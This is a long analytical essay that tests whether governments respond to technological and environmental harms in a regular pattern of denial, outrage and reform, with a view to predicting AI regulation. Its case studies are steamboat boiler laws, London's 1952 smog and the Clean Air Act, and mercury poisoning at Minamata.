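# How democracies respond to technological and environmental harms, and whether the pattern holds for AI

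## The claimed pattern and the terms used to test it

When a new technology or industrial product injures people or damages the environment, a democratic government can ban it, set a safety standard, send inspectors, make someone pay for the damage, or do nothing. Some writers think these responses follow a regular path in which companies and officials first deny the harm, the public becomes angry, often after a disaster, and legislators then pass a reform. This claim, the stage model for short, is about history, but people mostly use it to make predictions, lately about artificial intelligence (AI). If the path is regular, a government's inaction on AI today is weak evidence about what it will do in ten years.

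### Two versions of the claim

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes one version of the pattern in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). Congress was then considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, and President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. West expected a reversal because he saw a "common reform cycle" in which advocates promote a new tool, problems pile up, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with oversight. His examples are cars, television and the internet. He cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American adults reported concerns about AI as evidence that the public was already uneasy. He gives no statute or timespan for any of his three examples, so it is hard to say at what point his prediction would have failed.

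Greg Wilson, a programmer and teacher, is more interested in what companies argue. In *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), he describes a sequence of responses. Companies first contest the evidence, saying that the studies are flawed or the samples too small. They then appeal to uncertainty, saying that even if there is a problem, nobody knows enough to regulate it yet. Next they appeal to the market, arguing that consumers would buy safer products if they wanted them. They accept regulation only after it is imposed, when they discover that compliance costs less than they feared. Wilson also explains that the market argument should fail because buyers cannot judge a risk they cannot observe, such as whether a sedative crosses the placenta, so competition gives manufacturers little reason to remove it.

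Wilson's longer essay, *Regulation Works*, applies the sequence to more cases, and the pattern fits them less well. Tobacco took about forty years and a combination of lawsuits, journalism and health campaigns, and in his view the result was more a settlement than a solution. He argues that Londoners had found the Thames disgusting for two hundred years, and that enforceable law, not disgust, cleaned it. If he is right, public anger can last a long time without reform, and something else has to explain when reform happens.

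Three kinds of cases would count against the stage model: a reform that came before public anger, anger that led to no reform, and a harm that nobody in authority denied. Anger without reform counts only if there is a deadline for the reform, because otherwise a defender of the model can reply that it is still coming.

### What the theories predict

Political scientists and economists have been over this ground since the 1970s, and their accounts leave much more room for failure.

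Anthony Downs, an American economist, argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that public attention in the United States rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even a grave one. He named the process the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often at their worst, and some experts are alarmed while the public is not.
2. A dramatic event brings alarmed discovery, together with a euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem quickly.
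3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes from arrangements many of them enjoy. Cars cause smog, and millions like driving.
4. Interest declines, because people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and some newer issue takes the problem's place.
5. In the post-problem stage, attention revives now and then. Agencies and programmes from the peak usually survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack (or have lost) any intrinsic excitement. His account predicts that attention to these problems will fade while most of the harm remains. A series of cases in which public pressure stayed high until the harm was gone would be evidence against it.

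There is a gap in the account, though. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, point out that Downs leaves it unclear whether people notice the cost before or after government has acted. This makes a lot of difference. A surge that ends before a law passes may leave nothing behind, whereas one that ends afterwards leaves an agency with a budget and staff who want to keep their jobs. (Their own count of changes to US federal agencies between 1933 and 1982 found peaks, with activity typically higher after a peak than before it.)

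In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why a law passes at one moment and not another. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his framework as three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of these through statistics, reports on existing programmes, and disasters. The policy stream contains the available proposals. The politics stream covers party control, interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. A policy window is the period in which advocates can join the three streams, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting. According to the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon, the window closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal prevails.

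On this view, anger over a disaster should not produce a law unless a proposal is ready and a majority is willing to pass it. Evidence against the theory would be a substantial statute that legislators wrote from scratch after a disaster, or repeated cases where all three streams were in place and no law passed. The theory is easy to protect, because an analyst can infer that a window was open from the fact that a law passed. A fair test checks whether the draft bill and the votes existed before the disaster.

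Thomas Birkland studied disasters as potential focusing events. DeLeo and Taylor's group report that he defines these as events that are sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal a possible future harm, concentrate that harm on a place or a community, and become known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. They are called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed the dominant issues in their field. This finding concerns the agenda, and legislation doesn't always follow. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while American school shootings draw intense attention and seldom change policy. Evidence that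 sudden disasters change the agenda without leading to laws would therefore count against the stage model but not against Birkland's theory, which would be in trouble if such disasters regularly failed to change the agenda.

The definition also leaves out slow harms. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 does not meet it, since the pandemic unfolded gradually and experts had expected something like it. A poison that takes years to cause disease will usually show up first in statistics, which often attract no attention. In AI debates, a "warning shot" is an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself a catastrophe.

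The sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people reject the fact, claiming for example that the fumes are not making anyone ill. In interpretive denial, they accept the fact but dispute what it means, conceding that people are ill but blaming influenza. In implicatory denial, they accept both the fact and its meaning but reject the conclusion that anyone must act. Wilson's market argument is implicatory denial. His appeal to uncertainty can be any of the three, depending on what the speaker claims not to know.

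Cohen's scheme classifies denials and does not by itself predict their order, but it suggests checking whether officials and companies retreat from literal to implicatory denial as evidence accumulates. Cases in which they began with implicatory denial, or never denied anything, would count against this pattern. Officials sometimes reject a warning because it is wrong, so a denial may also be correct.

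### A worked example: steamboat boilers

Steamboats carried much of the trade of the American interior in the early nineteenth century. One historian estimated that their boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people across the United States between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives that estimate and then assembles better figures for the western rivers.

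In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill in the House of Representatives calling for an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers failed soon after it left committee. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst, but an 1832 bill that would have required federally funded inspections failed.

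The ignorance about boiler explosions was real, although Wilson describes a call for more study as a way of delaying. Many people believed that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. The Institute's team, which blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved this. The other obstacles were hardly literal denial either. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the subject, lists opposition from owners and disagreement about causes, but ranks doubt about whether Congress could interfere with private property at all as the most serious obstacle.

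Early in 1838 the Senate passed a safety bill at President Van Buren's urging. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and the House then acted. This sequence fits Kingdon's theory well because the proposal and the president's support preceded the disaster.

The law was weak. Under Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), a federal district judge appointed inspectors when an owner or captain applied. An inspector examined the boilers every six months, certified his opinion that they were sound, and collected five dollars from the owner. The Act prescribed no test. It made crew members guilty of manslaughter if their negligence killed someone, and in civil suits it treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few people sued. Langlois and colleagues' death rates and traffic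 estimates for the western rivers imply about 1,560 deaths from explosions between 1839 and 1852.

Congress tried again in 1852 with a law that created the Steam Boat Inspection Service, as *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) calls it. Its inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure, and they licensed pilots and engineers. Western shipowners wanted a new inspection system that the government would pay for, so they did not resist throughout.

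On the western rivers, deaths fell from 238 in 1852 to 10 in 1853, but rose to 114 in 1854. (The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives a toll of over 700 in the eight months before the law. If that is right, it must include deaths elsewhere.) Single years are noisy, so the statistical comparison is more useful. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions or deaths per mile travelled, and that the 1852 law had a clear effect. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend implied, and in 1860 it was a little over half.

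But explosions per million person-miles had already fallen by more than 90% between 1825 and 1851, while traffic grew about 36-fold. Better pumps and stronger boiler heads came into wide use shortly before the 1852 law, and the team suspect that federal research improved safety more than federal rules did. So the public grew angry about a risk that was shrinking for each traveller, and anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the law with much of the improvement that mechanics had made.

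Five dates are enough to compare a case like this with others.

| Date | What fixes it | Steamboat boilers |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Someone with relevant evidence or authority publicly identifies the danger | 1824, the *Aetna* and the House bill |
| First official dismissal or clearance | An authority rejects the warning, declares the product safe or lets a remedy drop | About 1824, the House bill dies |
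| Public trigger | An event or disclosure pushes the harm up the legislative agenda | April 1838, the *Moselle* |
| First binding rule | A government with power over most of the harm makes an enforceable rule | 7 July 1838 |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | Measured harm or exposure falls faster than the existing trend | 1852 |

The warning lag is the time from the first credible warning to the first binding rule, here 14 years (1824 to 1838). The trigger lag is the time from the public trigger to the same rule, here about three months at most. The fifth date is included because neither lag measures the 28 years between the warning and a law that worked.

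These numbers depend on which warning and which law are counted. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, which would cut the warning lag to two years. But *Invention & Technology*'s *The Future Of An Explosion* describes that law, and the laws other states modeled on it, as virtually ineffective, and they covered only travel within each state. The same article describes a city panel whose recommendations a state legislature ignored, apparently before 1824, so the warning lag may have been longer than 14 years.

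The trigger is the hardest of the five to define. The trigger lag is a matter of months if counted from the *Moselle*, but eight years if counted from the *Helen McGregor*. Choosing the last disaster before a law will always make disasters seem to produce laws quickly. The remedy is to record the earlier disasters too, including those followed by no action.

### Choosing cases that could break the pattern

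Nearly all of Wilson's examples are products that proved harmful and that governments eventually restrained. This selection on the outcome leaves out false alarms and harms that no government ever dealt with, so it makes the sequence look more regular than it is. The choice of examples affects predictions about AI because any such forecast depends on a reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares AI.

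A better set would include cases with different outcomes. Reform was slow for mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and for lead in petrol. Legislation came faster after London's smog of 1952 and the harm caused by the drug thalidomide. Governments acted on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, before most people could see any injury. The set should also include nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, where the reaction may have done more harm than good. For social media and children, both the size of the harm and the value of the remedies are still disputed.

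The seven cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are still a biased sample. All of them became national political issues, and none was a plain false alarm, meaning a warning that scientists raised and later withdrew. The cases can show how long governments took to act on sound warnings, but not how often officials are right to dismiss a warning.

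## London's smog of 1952 and the Clean Air Act

From 5 to 9 December 1952, a smog (a mixture of smoke and fog) covered London and killed about 4,000 people by the early official estimate. In July 1956 Parliament passed the Clean Air Act, which let councils stop people burning smoky coal at home. The case is weaker evidence for the stage model than the sequence of disaster and reform suggests, because ministers dismissed the problem mostly after the disaster, the public was slow to notice that anyone had died, and Britain was already moving away from coal when the Act passed.

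### How the smog formed

Air usually gets colder with height, so warm smoke from a chimney keeps rising and disperses. In early December 1952, high pressure brought cold, still weather to London. The ground lost heat and chilled the air just above it, leaving warmer air on top. Smoke stops rising when it reaches air as warm as itself, so this temperature inversion trapped it near the ground. Fog formed in the damp air underneath and blocked the sunlight that would have warmed the ground and broken up the inversion.

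Londoners burned extra coal because of the cold, much of it low-grade, since Britain exported its better coal. Farran, in *The Great London Smog of 1952*, quotes an estimate that the city's chimneys and exhaust pipes gave off 1,000 tons of smoke particles and 370 tons of sulphur dioxide a day. Nobody knows exactly how dirty the air became. The City of London's health officials measured smoke by drawing air through white filter paper and matching the stain to a scale of shades. According to their report, now in the Wellcome Library, the deposits during the smog were so heavy that the recorded figures were much too low.

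Two earlier disasters had shown that trapped air pollution could kill. In December 1930, fog trapped factory fumes in the Meuse valley in Belgium, and about 60 people died. Jean Firket, a pathologist who investigated, warned that a similar fog over London might kill 3,200. In October 1948, a temperature inversion held the fumes of a zinc works and a steel plant over Donora, a mill town in Pennsylvania. Twenty people died outright, and the epidemiologist Devra Davis estimated that 50 more died within a month, according to Raloff.

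London had its own, more ambiguous warnings. A newspaper account from 1861, reprinted as *The Effect of the Frost upon Public Health*, describes many people collapsing on a day of dense, sooty fog. The writer blamed the cold for most of that winter's deaths. Smog and cold weather arrive together, so deaths from smog could always be blamed on the cold.

### Counting the dead

Ministry of Health doctors connected the smog to the rise in deaths within days. Nicol (1952) reported 4,703 deaths in Greater London for the week ending 13 December, up from 2,062 the week before, in *Smoke-Laden Fog*, a ministry statement to the medical press dated 19 December. Nicol thought the smog could largely explain the rise in deaths from heart and lung disease among older people.

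Statisticians estimate the death toll by subtracting the deaths they would have expected anyway from the deaths registered. The same week of 1951 had 1,852 deaths, so the excess for this one week was 2,851. In a seminar record published as *The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005), the social policy scholar Roy Parker, who had lived through the smog, recalled that the General Register Office arrived at 4,000 after ten weeks and that everyone quoted this figure from then on. A Ministry of Health report of 1954 used several methods, but none counted deaths after 20 December. Deaths stayed well above normal until March, and the ministry put this down mainly to influenza.

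*Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952* (Bell and Davis, 2001) extended the period to the end of February and put the total at about 12,000 deaths. It used insurance claims, hospital admissions and pneumonia cases as well as death records. Nearly all of the difference from earlier counts comes from 8,275 excess deaths between 21 December and 28 February, so the dispute is about how many of these influenza caused.

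Data from a general practice in Greater London with about 6,000 patients allow a rough estimate of deaths from influenza. That winter 6% of its patients had influenza, a rate similar to that among unvaccinated volunteers in a vaccine trial. Over the years, about 0.2% of the practice's influenza cases were fatal. In a population of 8.6 million, those rates imply about 1,030 deaths. For influenza to explain almost all of the excess deaths, four times as many people would have had to catch it, and twice as large a share of them would have had to die. Even the government's figure of 5,655 influenza deaths for January to March, which covered the whole of England, leaves more than 2,600 excess deaths unexplained.

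So influenza probably wasn't the main cause, but the figure of 12,000 is still uncertain. In a practice that size, a fatality rate of 0.2% is about one death in a typical epidemic year, which is very little evidence. The calculation also measures excess deaths against a single earlier winter that had no influenza epidemic or extreme smog, so any ordinary bad winter would look deadly by comparison. And pollution stayed above normal through January, so some of the later deaths may have been caused by London's everyday smoke rather than the five days of smog. That would strengthen the case for cleaning the air, though it would also mean the smog itself was less deadly than the 12,000 figure suggests.

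### Dismissal after the disaster

At first the newspapers wrote about stranded traffic, cancelled sport, street crime and the prize cattle that died at the Smithfield Show. Fog and bronchitis were so familiar that Parker, then a student in London, did not realise anything exceptional had happened, even though his father, a locomotive driver, spent that weekend gasping for breath.

Alarm grew after the figures came out. Norman Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons in May 1953 that no subject had brought him more letters since his election in 1945. But the public reacted more quietly than it had to that winter's East Coast floods. The Spectator (1953) observed that people had raised money for the families of the 307 dead and missing in the floods, and that nobody had thought of doing so after the smog.

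Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible for housing and local government, resisted. According to Hansard (1953), the official record of Parliament's debates, he said on 27 January that he was "not satisfied that further general legislation is needed at present". He cited economic considerations and the difficulty of changing the whole country's heating. In Cohen's terms this was implicatory denial, since Macmillan didn't dispute the deaths. On 8 May, nearly five months after Nicol's statement, his junior minister, Ernest Marples, did dispute their cause. He accepted Dodds's figures but doubted that the smog had choked thousands of people (Hansard, 1953). The government had moved from implicatory to interpretive denial, though one would expect the reverse as evidence accumulates. Yet in the same speech Marples announced a committee of inquiry into air pollution.

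Parker attributes the resistance mostly to priorities and practical obstacles. Macmillan had promised to build 300,000 houses, and only one civil servant in his ministry dealt with air pollution. About 12 million household grates could not burn smokeless fuel, which was in short supply anyway, and the Conservatives worried about how voters would react if the government interfered with their fires. According to Parker, Macmillan gave way because another winter was coming and because an influential group of Conservative backbenchers wanted Britain to depend less on coal, partly to weaken the miners' union. If Parker is right, some of the political support for clean air had little to do with health.

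By July the committee had a chairman, the engineer Sir Hugh Beaver. Farran quotes a private memorandum of 18 November in which Macmillan discussed smog masks, warning signals and longer-term remedies such as better stoves, and added, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy". Farran places the memorandum before the committee's creation, but Hansard (1953) records Beaver's appointment on 21 July. Macmillan therefore wrote it while the committee was already at work, and it suggests that he did not expect much from the inquiry.

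In its interim report of December 1953, the committee identified domestic fires as the greatest source of the smoke and argued that it would be hard to justify imposing costs on industry while leaving homes alone. In its final report, in 1954, it estimated that air pollution did £250 million of damage a year, not counting illness or death, and that wasted heat cost another £25 million to £50 million. Macmillan had objected on economic grounds, but these estimates were an economic argument for acting. The committee thought that its proposals might cut smoke by as much as 80% over ten to fifteen years.

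The Clean Air Act's main remedy, the smokeless zone, existed before the smog. Manchester had one in its centre, and the City of London, the small district at the centre of the capital, had included a similar clause in a 1946 bill. A City health report in the Wellcome Library predicted that the clause would be received very differently after the smog, and the City obtained its powers in 1954. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, because the smog increased support for an existing proposal.

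Even then, the government needed pressure to act. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, introduced a private member's bill (one sponsored by an individual MP rather than the government) based on Beaver's recommendations. He withdrew it when ministers promised their own bill, which Farran describes as somewhat weaker.

### What the Act required and who paid

The UK Parliament's *Clean Air Act, 1956* made it an offence to let dark smoke out of a chimney. The ban also covered railway engines and boats in inland and harbour waters. Defences included an unforeseeable breakdown or a lack of suitable fuel, and for seven years occupiers could also plead that it had not been practicable to alter the building. New industrial furnaces had to be smokeless "so far as practicable". The Act did not set a limit for sulphur dioxide.

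The Clean Air Act let councils control smoke from homes, the largest source, but did not require them to. A council could declare a smoke control area if the minister confirmed the order. Within that area, any chimney smoke was an offence unless it came from an authorised fuel, such as coke.

The council had to repay 70% of the approved cost of adapting an existing private home, and central government could refund four-sevenths of that payment. With that refund, the Treasury paid 40% of the cost, the council 30% and the owner or occupier 30%. The council could also choose to cover the household's share. If a tenant bought an easily removed stove, the council held back half of the grant for two years to make sure the stove stayed.

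Implementation was slow. The Act was not fully in force until 1 June 1958, according to the notes to the revised *Clean Air Act 1956* (1956). Farran, citing figures from Parliament, reports that by the end of October 1959, 104 smoke control orders were operating in England and Wales, and 183 of about 300 authorities in the smokiest districts had submitted five-year programmes. Councils were short of money, smokeless fuel ran out in places, and mining districts were reluctant because miners received part of their pay in coal.

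Official denial continued after the Act passed. *Fear of political embarrassment led to government cover up*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes how the Medical Research Council planned in 1957 to say that air pollution might cause up to 30% of lung cancers, and a Cabinet committee feared this would be embarrassing.

### Whether the Act cleared the air

Smoke fell a great deal after the 1950s, but Britain was changing its fuels for other reasons. In 1955 the railways announced a plan to phase out steam engines, and the government approved new nuclear power stations. At the seminar that Berridge and Taylor edited, Alison Macfarlane recalled that her father, who ran a service advising industry on burning coal efficiently, had said his work was getting easier because so many firms were moving to oil. The service was meant to save fuel and grew out of committees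 that had met in 1952. Bassetlaw District Council's *Legislative Background* attributes the fall in smoke jointly to smoke control areas, natural gas and changes in industry.

Macfarlane also gave an example in the Act's favour. A health officer in Borehamwood, north of London, had been unable to stop a local firm from polluting its neighbours' air with smoke until the Act gave him the power. In at least this one case, the law worked where the market had not.

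The Health Foundation's *Clean Air Act 1956* reports that death rates among men in Greater London fell by almost half after the legislation. This is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because medicine, housing and incomes all changed over the same decades. The steamboat law of 1852 presents a similar problem, since boilers were already improving before it passed.

Farran regards the move to oil and gas as partly a consequence of smoke control, so fuel switching is not simply a rival explanation. This view is plausible because a household in a controlled area had to change its fuel or its fireplace and could recover most of the cost. One way to test it would be to compare districts that declared smoke control areas early with similar districts that waited. If both gave up coal equally fast, the Act did little to change how homes were heated.

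The smog of 4 to 7 December 1962 is a partial test of the Clean Air Act. It killed an estimated 300 to 700 people, far fewer than the 4,000 in the early count for 1952. That count is a fairer comparison than the figure of 12,000, which covers nearly three months. However, the 1962 smog was a day shorter, and no two smogs have the same weather. The lower death toll also doesn't show that the Act was the cause, because its seven-year defence for old buildings still had seven months to run and many Londoners still burned coal legally. Over 60% of premises in Greater London were in smoke control areas by 1969, so the Act's largest effect on homes, if it had one, probably came after 1962.

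### The five dates

| Date | London's smog |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | December 1930, the Meuse valley |
| First official dismissal or clearance | 27 January 1953, Macmillan tells the Commons that he sees no need for further general legislation |
| Public trigger | 5–9 December 1952 |
| First binding rule | 5 July 1956, the Clean Air Act |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | Uncertain: smoke fell after the 1956 Act, but the Act's share of the fall is unknown |

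The warning lag is about twenty-five and a half years, or under eight if Donora is the first warning. The trigger lag is three years and seven months. Parliament passed laws against black smoke from London's furnaces as early as 1853, but they did not cover private homes, so they do not count as a rule covering most of the harm. The City of London's 1954 powers covered homes, but only within the City's boundaries.

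## Mercury poisoning at Minamata

The poison at Minamata, a town on the southern Japanese island of Kyushu, came from one factory, and its owner, Chisso, concealed a great deal about the cause. No single polluter could have done this in London, where the smoke came from millions of household fires. In November 1956, university researchers blamed a new disease on fish from the bay and suspected the factory's waste water. The government did not accept this explanation until September 1968, four months after Chisso had stopped using the process responsible. The stage model correctly predicts the denial, but an outburst of anger in 1959 produced no reform, and no law ended the pollution.

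### How the mercury reached people

From 1932 the factory made acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics, by reacting acetylene gas with water over a mercury catalyst. Some of the mercury turned into methylmercury, which the factory discharged in its waste water. It built up in fish and shellfish, and then in the people and cats that ate them. In people it damaged the nervous system. Patients had numb hands and feet, lost peripheral vision, slurred their words and staggered. The worst affected had convulsions, fell into a coma and died.

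In 1951 Chisso changed the process to increase production. One estimate is that its methylmercury waste then grew more than eightfold by 1959, according to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a chapter by Yorifuji, Tsuda and Harada. (Masazumi Harada, a doctor, had studied the disease since 1961 and accompanied patients to a United Nations conference in 1972. The chapter is sympathetic to the victims, though it draws on company, government and court documents.)

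Methylmercury also harmed children before birth. Doctors believed that the placenta kept poisons out, so when Harada met a disabled five-year-old who had never eaten fish, he accepted the diagnosis of cerebral palsy. The boy's mother told him that her son had absorbed the mercury from the fish she ate while pregnant. Harada dismissed this as an amateur's idea, but she was right. In the three most contaminated districts, 13 of 188 children (6.9%) born between 1955 and 1958 had severe symptoms resembling cerebral palsy, compared with a national cerebral palsy rate of between 0.2% and 0.6%. Officials told mothers who wanted help with medical costs to wait until some of the children had died and been autopsied.

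### Warnings and refusals, 1952–1958

In 1952, after fishermen complained, an inspector from Kumamoto Prefecture, the regional government, visited the factory and recommended analysing its waste water. The prefecture did not follow up. Around 1953, cats that ate local fish began to convulse and run in circles. By August 1954, one village had so few cats left that mice had become a nuisance.

On 1 May 1956 a doctor at Chisso's hospital told the public health centre about several patients with an unknown disease of the nervous system. Officials suspected an infection, moved patients to an isolation ward and sprayed their homes with disinfectant. On 3 November researchers from Kumamoto University reported that the disease was not contagious but came from eating fish contaminated with a heavy metal, and that effluent from Chisso's factory was the likely source. In February 1957 they recommended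 banning fishing or using the Food Sanitation Act, which let local authorities prohibit the sale of poisonous food. A team from the national health ministry reached much the same view in March. It had found a patient in each of the seven families in one district.

The prefecture could have applied the Act itself, but it asked the ministry for an opinion. Masayoshi Yamaguchi, head of the ministry's public health bureau, replied on 11 September 1957. He advised the prefecture to keep warning people not to eat the fish, but said it could not ban them because there was no clear evidence that every fish in the area was poisonous. In Cohen's terms this was implicatory denial, since Yamaguchi accepted that the fish were dangerous but rejected a ban.

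The government argued in 1990 that it could not have used the Act in 1957 because nobody had yet identified the poison. But another prefecture, Shizuoka, had used the Act against poisonous shellfish in 1950 without knowing what the poison was, so the uncertainty about mercury, though real, was not a legal obstacle.

In July 1958 Yamaguchi told other ministries and local governments that the factory's waste had contaminated the fish. He later said in court that he had expected the prefecture to act. The prefecture had been waiting for his ministry to act.

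In September Chisso moved the acetaldehyde drain from the bay to the mouth of the Minamata River. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company hospital, objected that if people near the river fell ill, it would prove that the waste was the cause. From 1959, patients appeared in villages along the coast of the wider Shiranui Sea.

### What Chisso and the trade ministry did in 1959

The university team took until 22 July 1959 to conclude that the poison was mercury. They had ruled it out early on because they assumed nobody would throw such an expensive metal into the sea. When they asked Chisso in 1957 what it made, the company did not mention acetaldehyde.

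Chisso replied that no similar disease had appeared near other factories using the same process, and that no known reaction could turn its inorganic mercury into the organic kind. But one of its own researchers had shown in 1951 that the process produced organic mercury. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) made the same two arguments to other officials in November. As in London after the smog, the government had moved from implicatory denial to disputing the cause, even as the evidence grew stronger. This was partly because a different ministry was now speaking for the government.

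The argument about other factories was reasonable at the time. Later research showed that Minamata was different because Chisso made more acetaldehyde, produced more methylmercury per tonne, and used water high in chloride, which turned the methylmercury into a form that escaped more easily during distillation.

Chisso had better evidence by then. Hosokawa had given a cat, number 400 in his experiments, waste water from the acetaldehyde process every day for 78 days, and on 7 October 1959 it showed the symptoms of Minamata disease. The company kept the result secret and stopped him from doing more experiments until 1960.

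The fishermen did not know about the cat, but the mercury finding was public and they could no longer sell their catch. On 2 November about 4,000 of them rallied to demand an inspection by members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then broke into the factory and wrecked its offices. In *Minamata disease*, Jun Ui argues that without this riot the disease would never have become national news. But the factory's trade union, the Japan Socialist Party and much of the public condemned the fishermen.

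Ten days after the riot, a health ministry committee named organic mercury as the cause. It did not name Chisso, because an official had told the members that the factory's role was not scientifically proven. The ministry then dissolved the committee.

MITI ordered Chisso to move its wastewater drain back to the bay and install a treatment plant by the end of the year. The plant did not remove methylmercury, and Chisso gave the university researchers a fake sample that hid this. Most residents thought the problem would soon be over.

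In the same weeks, Chisso agreed to pay "sympathy money" of 300,000 yen (about $830) for each death and 100,000 yen a year for each surviving adult. In return, victims gave up any further claim, even if Chisso's waste was later found to have caused the disease. Ui adds that the company could stop paying if its waste was found not to be the cause. He takes these terms as proof that Chisso knew it was responsible, although a cautious lawyer might have drafted them for a client who was unsure. The experiment on cat 400, two months earlier, is much stronger evidence that Chisso knew.

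Attention soon faded, as Downs would predict, but because people thought they already had a solution rather than because they had realized what one would cost. A dispute over Japan's security treaty with the United States filled the news in 1960, and a committee funded mainly by Chisso promoted rival theories of the disease, including one that blamed rotten fish. That year the prefecture tested the hair of healthy fishermen and found a median of 30 parts per million of mercury in Minamata, compared with 2.1 in Kumamoto city, but it did not tell the fishermen the results. In 1962 Katsuro Irukayama, a professor of hygiene at Kumamoto University, extracted methylmercury from the factory's sludge, but still nobody regulated the factory.

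### Why naming the cause took twelve years

Elections gave the victims in Minamata little protection because so many voters depended on Chisso. At least 3,811 of the town's 19,819 workers had jobs at the factory in 1960. The mayor for most of the period had developed the acetaldehyde process and later managed the factory. Ui reports that the company and related businesses provided 60% of the town's taxes, and that most councillors had some connection with the factory. Downs described a similar situation, in which a minority suffers from an arrangement that benefits a majority.

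National growth policy also protected the factory. By 1959 Chisso made 85% of Japan's octanol, a plastics ingredient that the country had previously imported. In the late 1950s MITI officials demanded every week that the agency responsible for water quality never ban the waste water. One of the officials involved was later asked why he had gone beyond the law to import polio vaccine but had not used the Food Sanitation Act at Minamata. He answered that there had been no Chisso behind the polio outbreak.

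Most of the early victims were from poor fishing families, far from Tokyo. They could not afford to stop fishing, and after the scare about infection their neighbours avoided them. According to Irish Environment's *R.I.P. Ishimure Michiko, 1928*, an obituary of a writer who championed the victims, shopkeepers made them leave their money on the floor and picked it up with chopsticks. Families hid their symptoms, which made the delay worse because hidden cases do not appear in the statistics. Few new patients came forward after 1960, and researchers took this as a sign that the disease was ending.

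It is harder to say how much the victims' standing mattered by itself. In 1958, when waste from a paper mill damaged fisheries in Tokyo, the metropolitan government halted production. The European Environment Agency's chapter treats this as evidence of discrimination against poor people in a distant region. But a paper mill was also easier to shut than the country's leading chemical works, so the company's importance could also explain the difference. The victims' poverty most clearly affected the 1959 contracts, since people with savings or lawyers would have been less likely to sign away their claims.

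### Niigata, the courts and the Pollution Diet

In January 1965 the same disease appeared in Niigata, on the other side of the country, near a factory owned by Showa Denko, Japan's second-largest acetaldehyde producer. The outbreak refuted the argument that other factories had caused no disease. It affected more than 1,500 people, and the government could probably have prevented it by acting on what researchers knew by 1962.

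Niigata victims sued Showa Denko in 1967. On 26 September 1968 the government finally accepted that Chisso and Showa Denko had caused the disease. Chisso had ended acetaldehyde production on 18 May that year because it no longer needed the product, so by then the admission cost industry little. Chisso's factory had put 488 tonnes of mercury into the sea between 1932 and 1968.

By this time researchers had also documented harm from dirty air in the cities, cadmium in Toyama and arsenic in Miyazaki, and the public mood had changed. The Diet passed a law on relief for pollution victims in 1969. In late 1970, in a session known as the Pollution Diet, it passed 14 pollution laws, including one that allowed nationwide limits on factory effluent. The government set up an Environment Agency in July 1971. Minamata and Niigata added to the public pressure for these measures, but Minamata had been national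 news since 1959 without leading to any such law. The Diet acted once pollution had become a problem for large numbers of voters, including people in the cities.

The courts did more for the victims. In 1962 Ui, then a graduate student, and the photographer Shisei Kuwabara found a note about the cat experiments in a factory doctor's room, and Kuwabara photographed it while the doctor was out. Hosokawa confirmed the result in 1970, testifying from his hospital bed in a lawsuit against Chisso. On 20 March 1973 the Kumamoto District Court ordered the company to pay compensation and declared the sympathy-money contracts void.

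The historian Timothy George's book presents the victims' struggle as an example of how ordinary citizens make democracy work, according to The Japan Times' *Making the polluter pay* (2001). This fairly describes how the victims won compensation, but the poisoning stopped because of a commercial decision.

### Who counts as a patient

In Japan, the dispute over who has the disease has lasted much longer than the denial of its cause. Only certified patients qualify for full compensation. In 1971 the new Environment Agency told certification committees to presume Minamata disease if someone had eaten contaminated fish and had a characteristic symptom, even if another cause was possible. Applications rose sharply after the 1973 judgment, and in 1977 the agency began to require a combination of symptoms. *Minamata at 50* attributes the change to fear of the cost. In 1978 Kumamoto Prefecture began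 borrowing to help Chisso pay compensation, which gave the prefecture a financial interest in certifying fewer patients.

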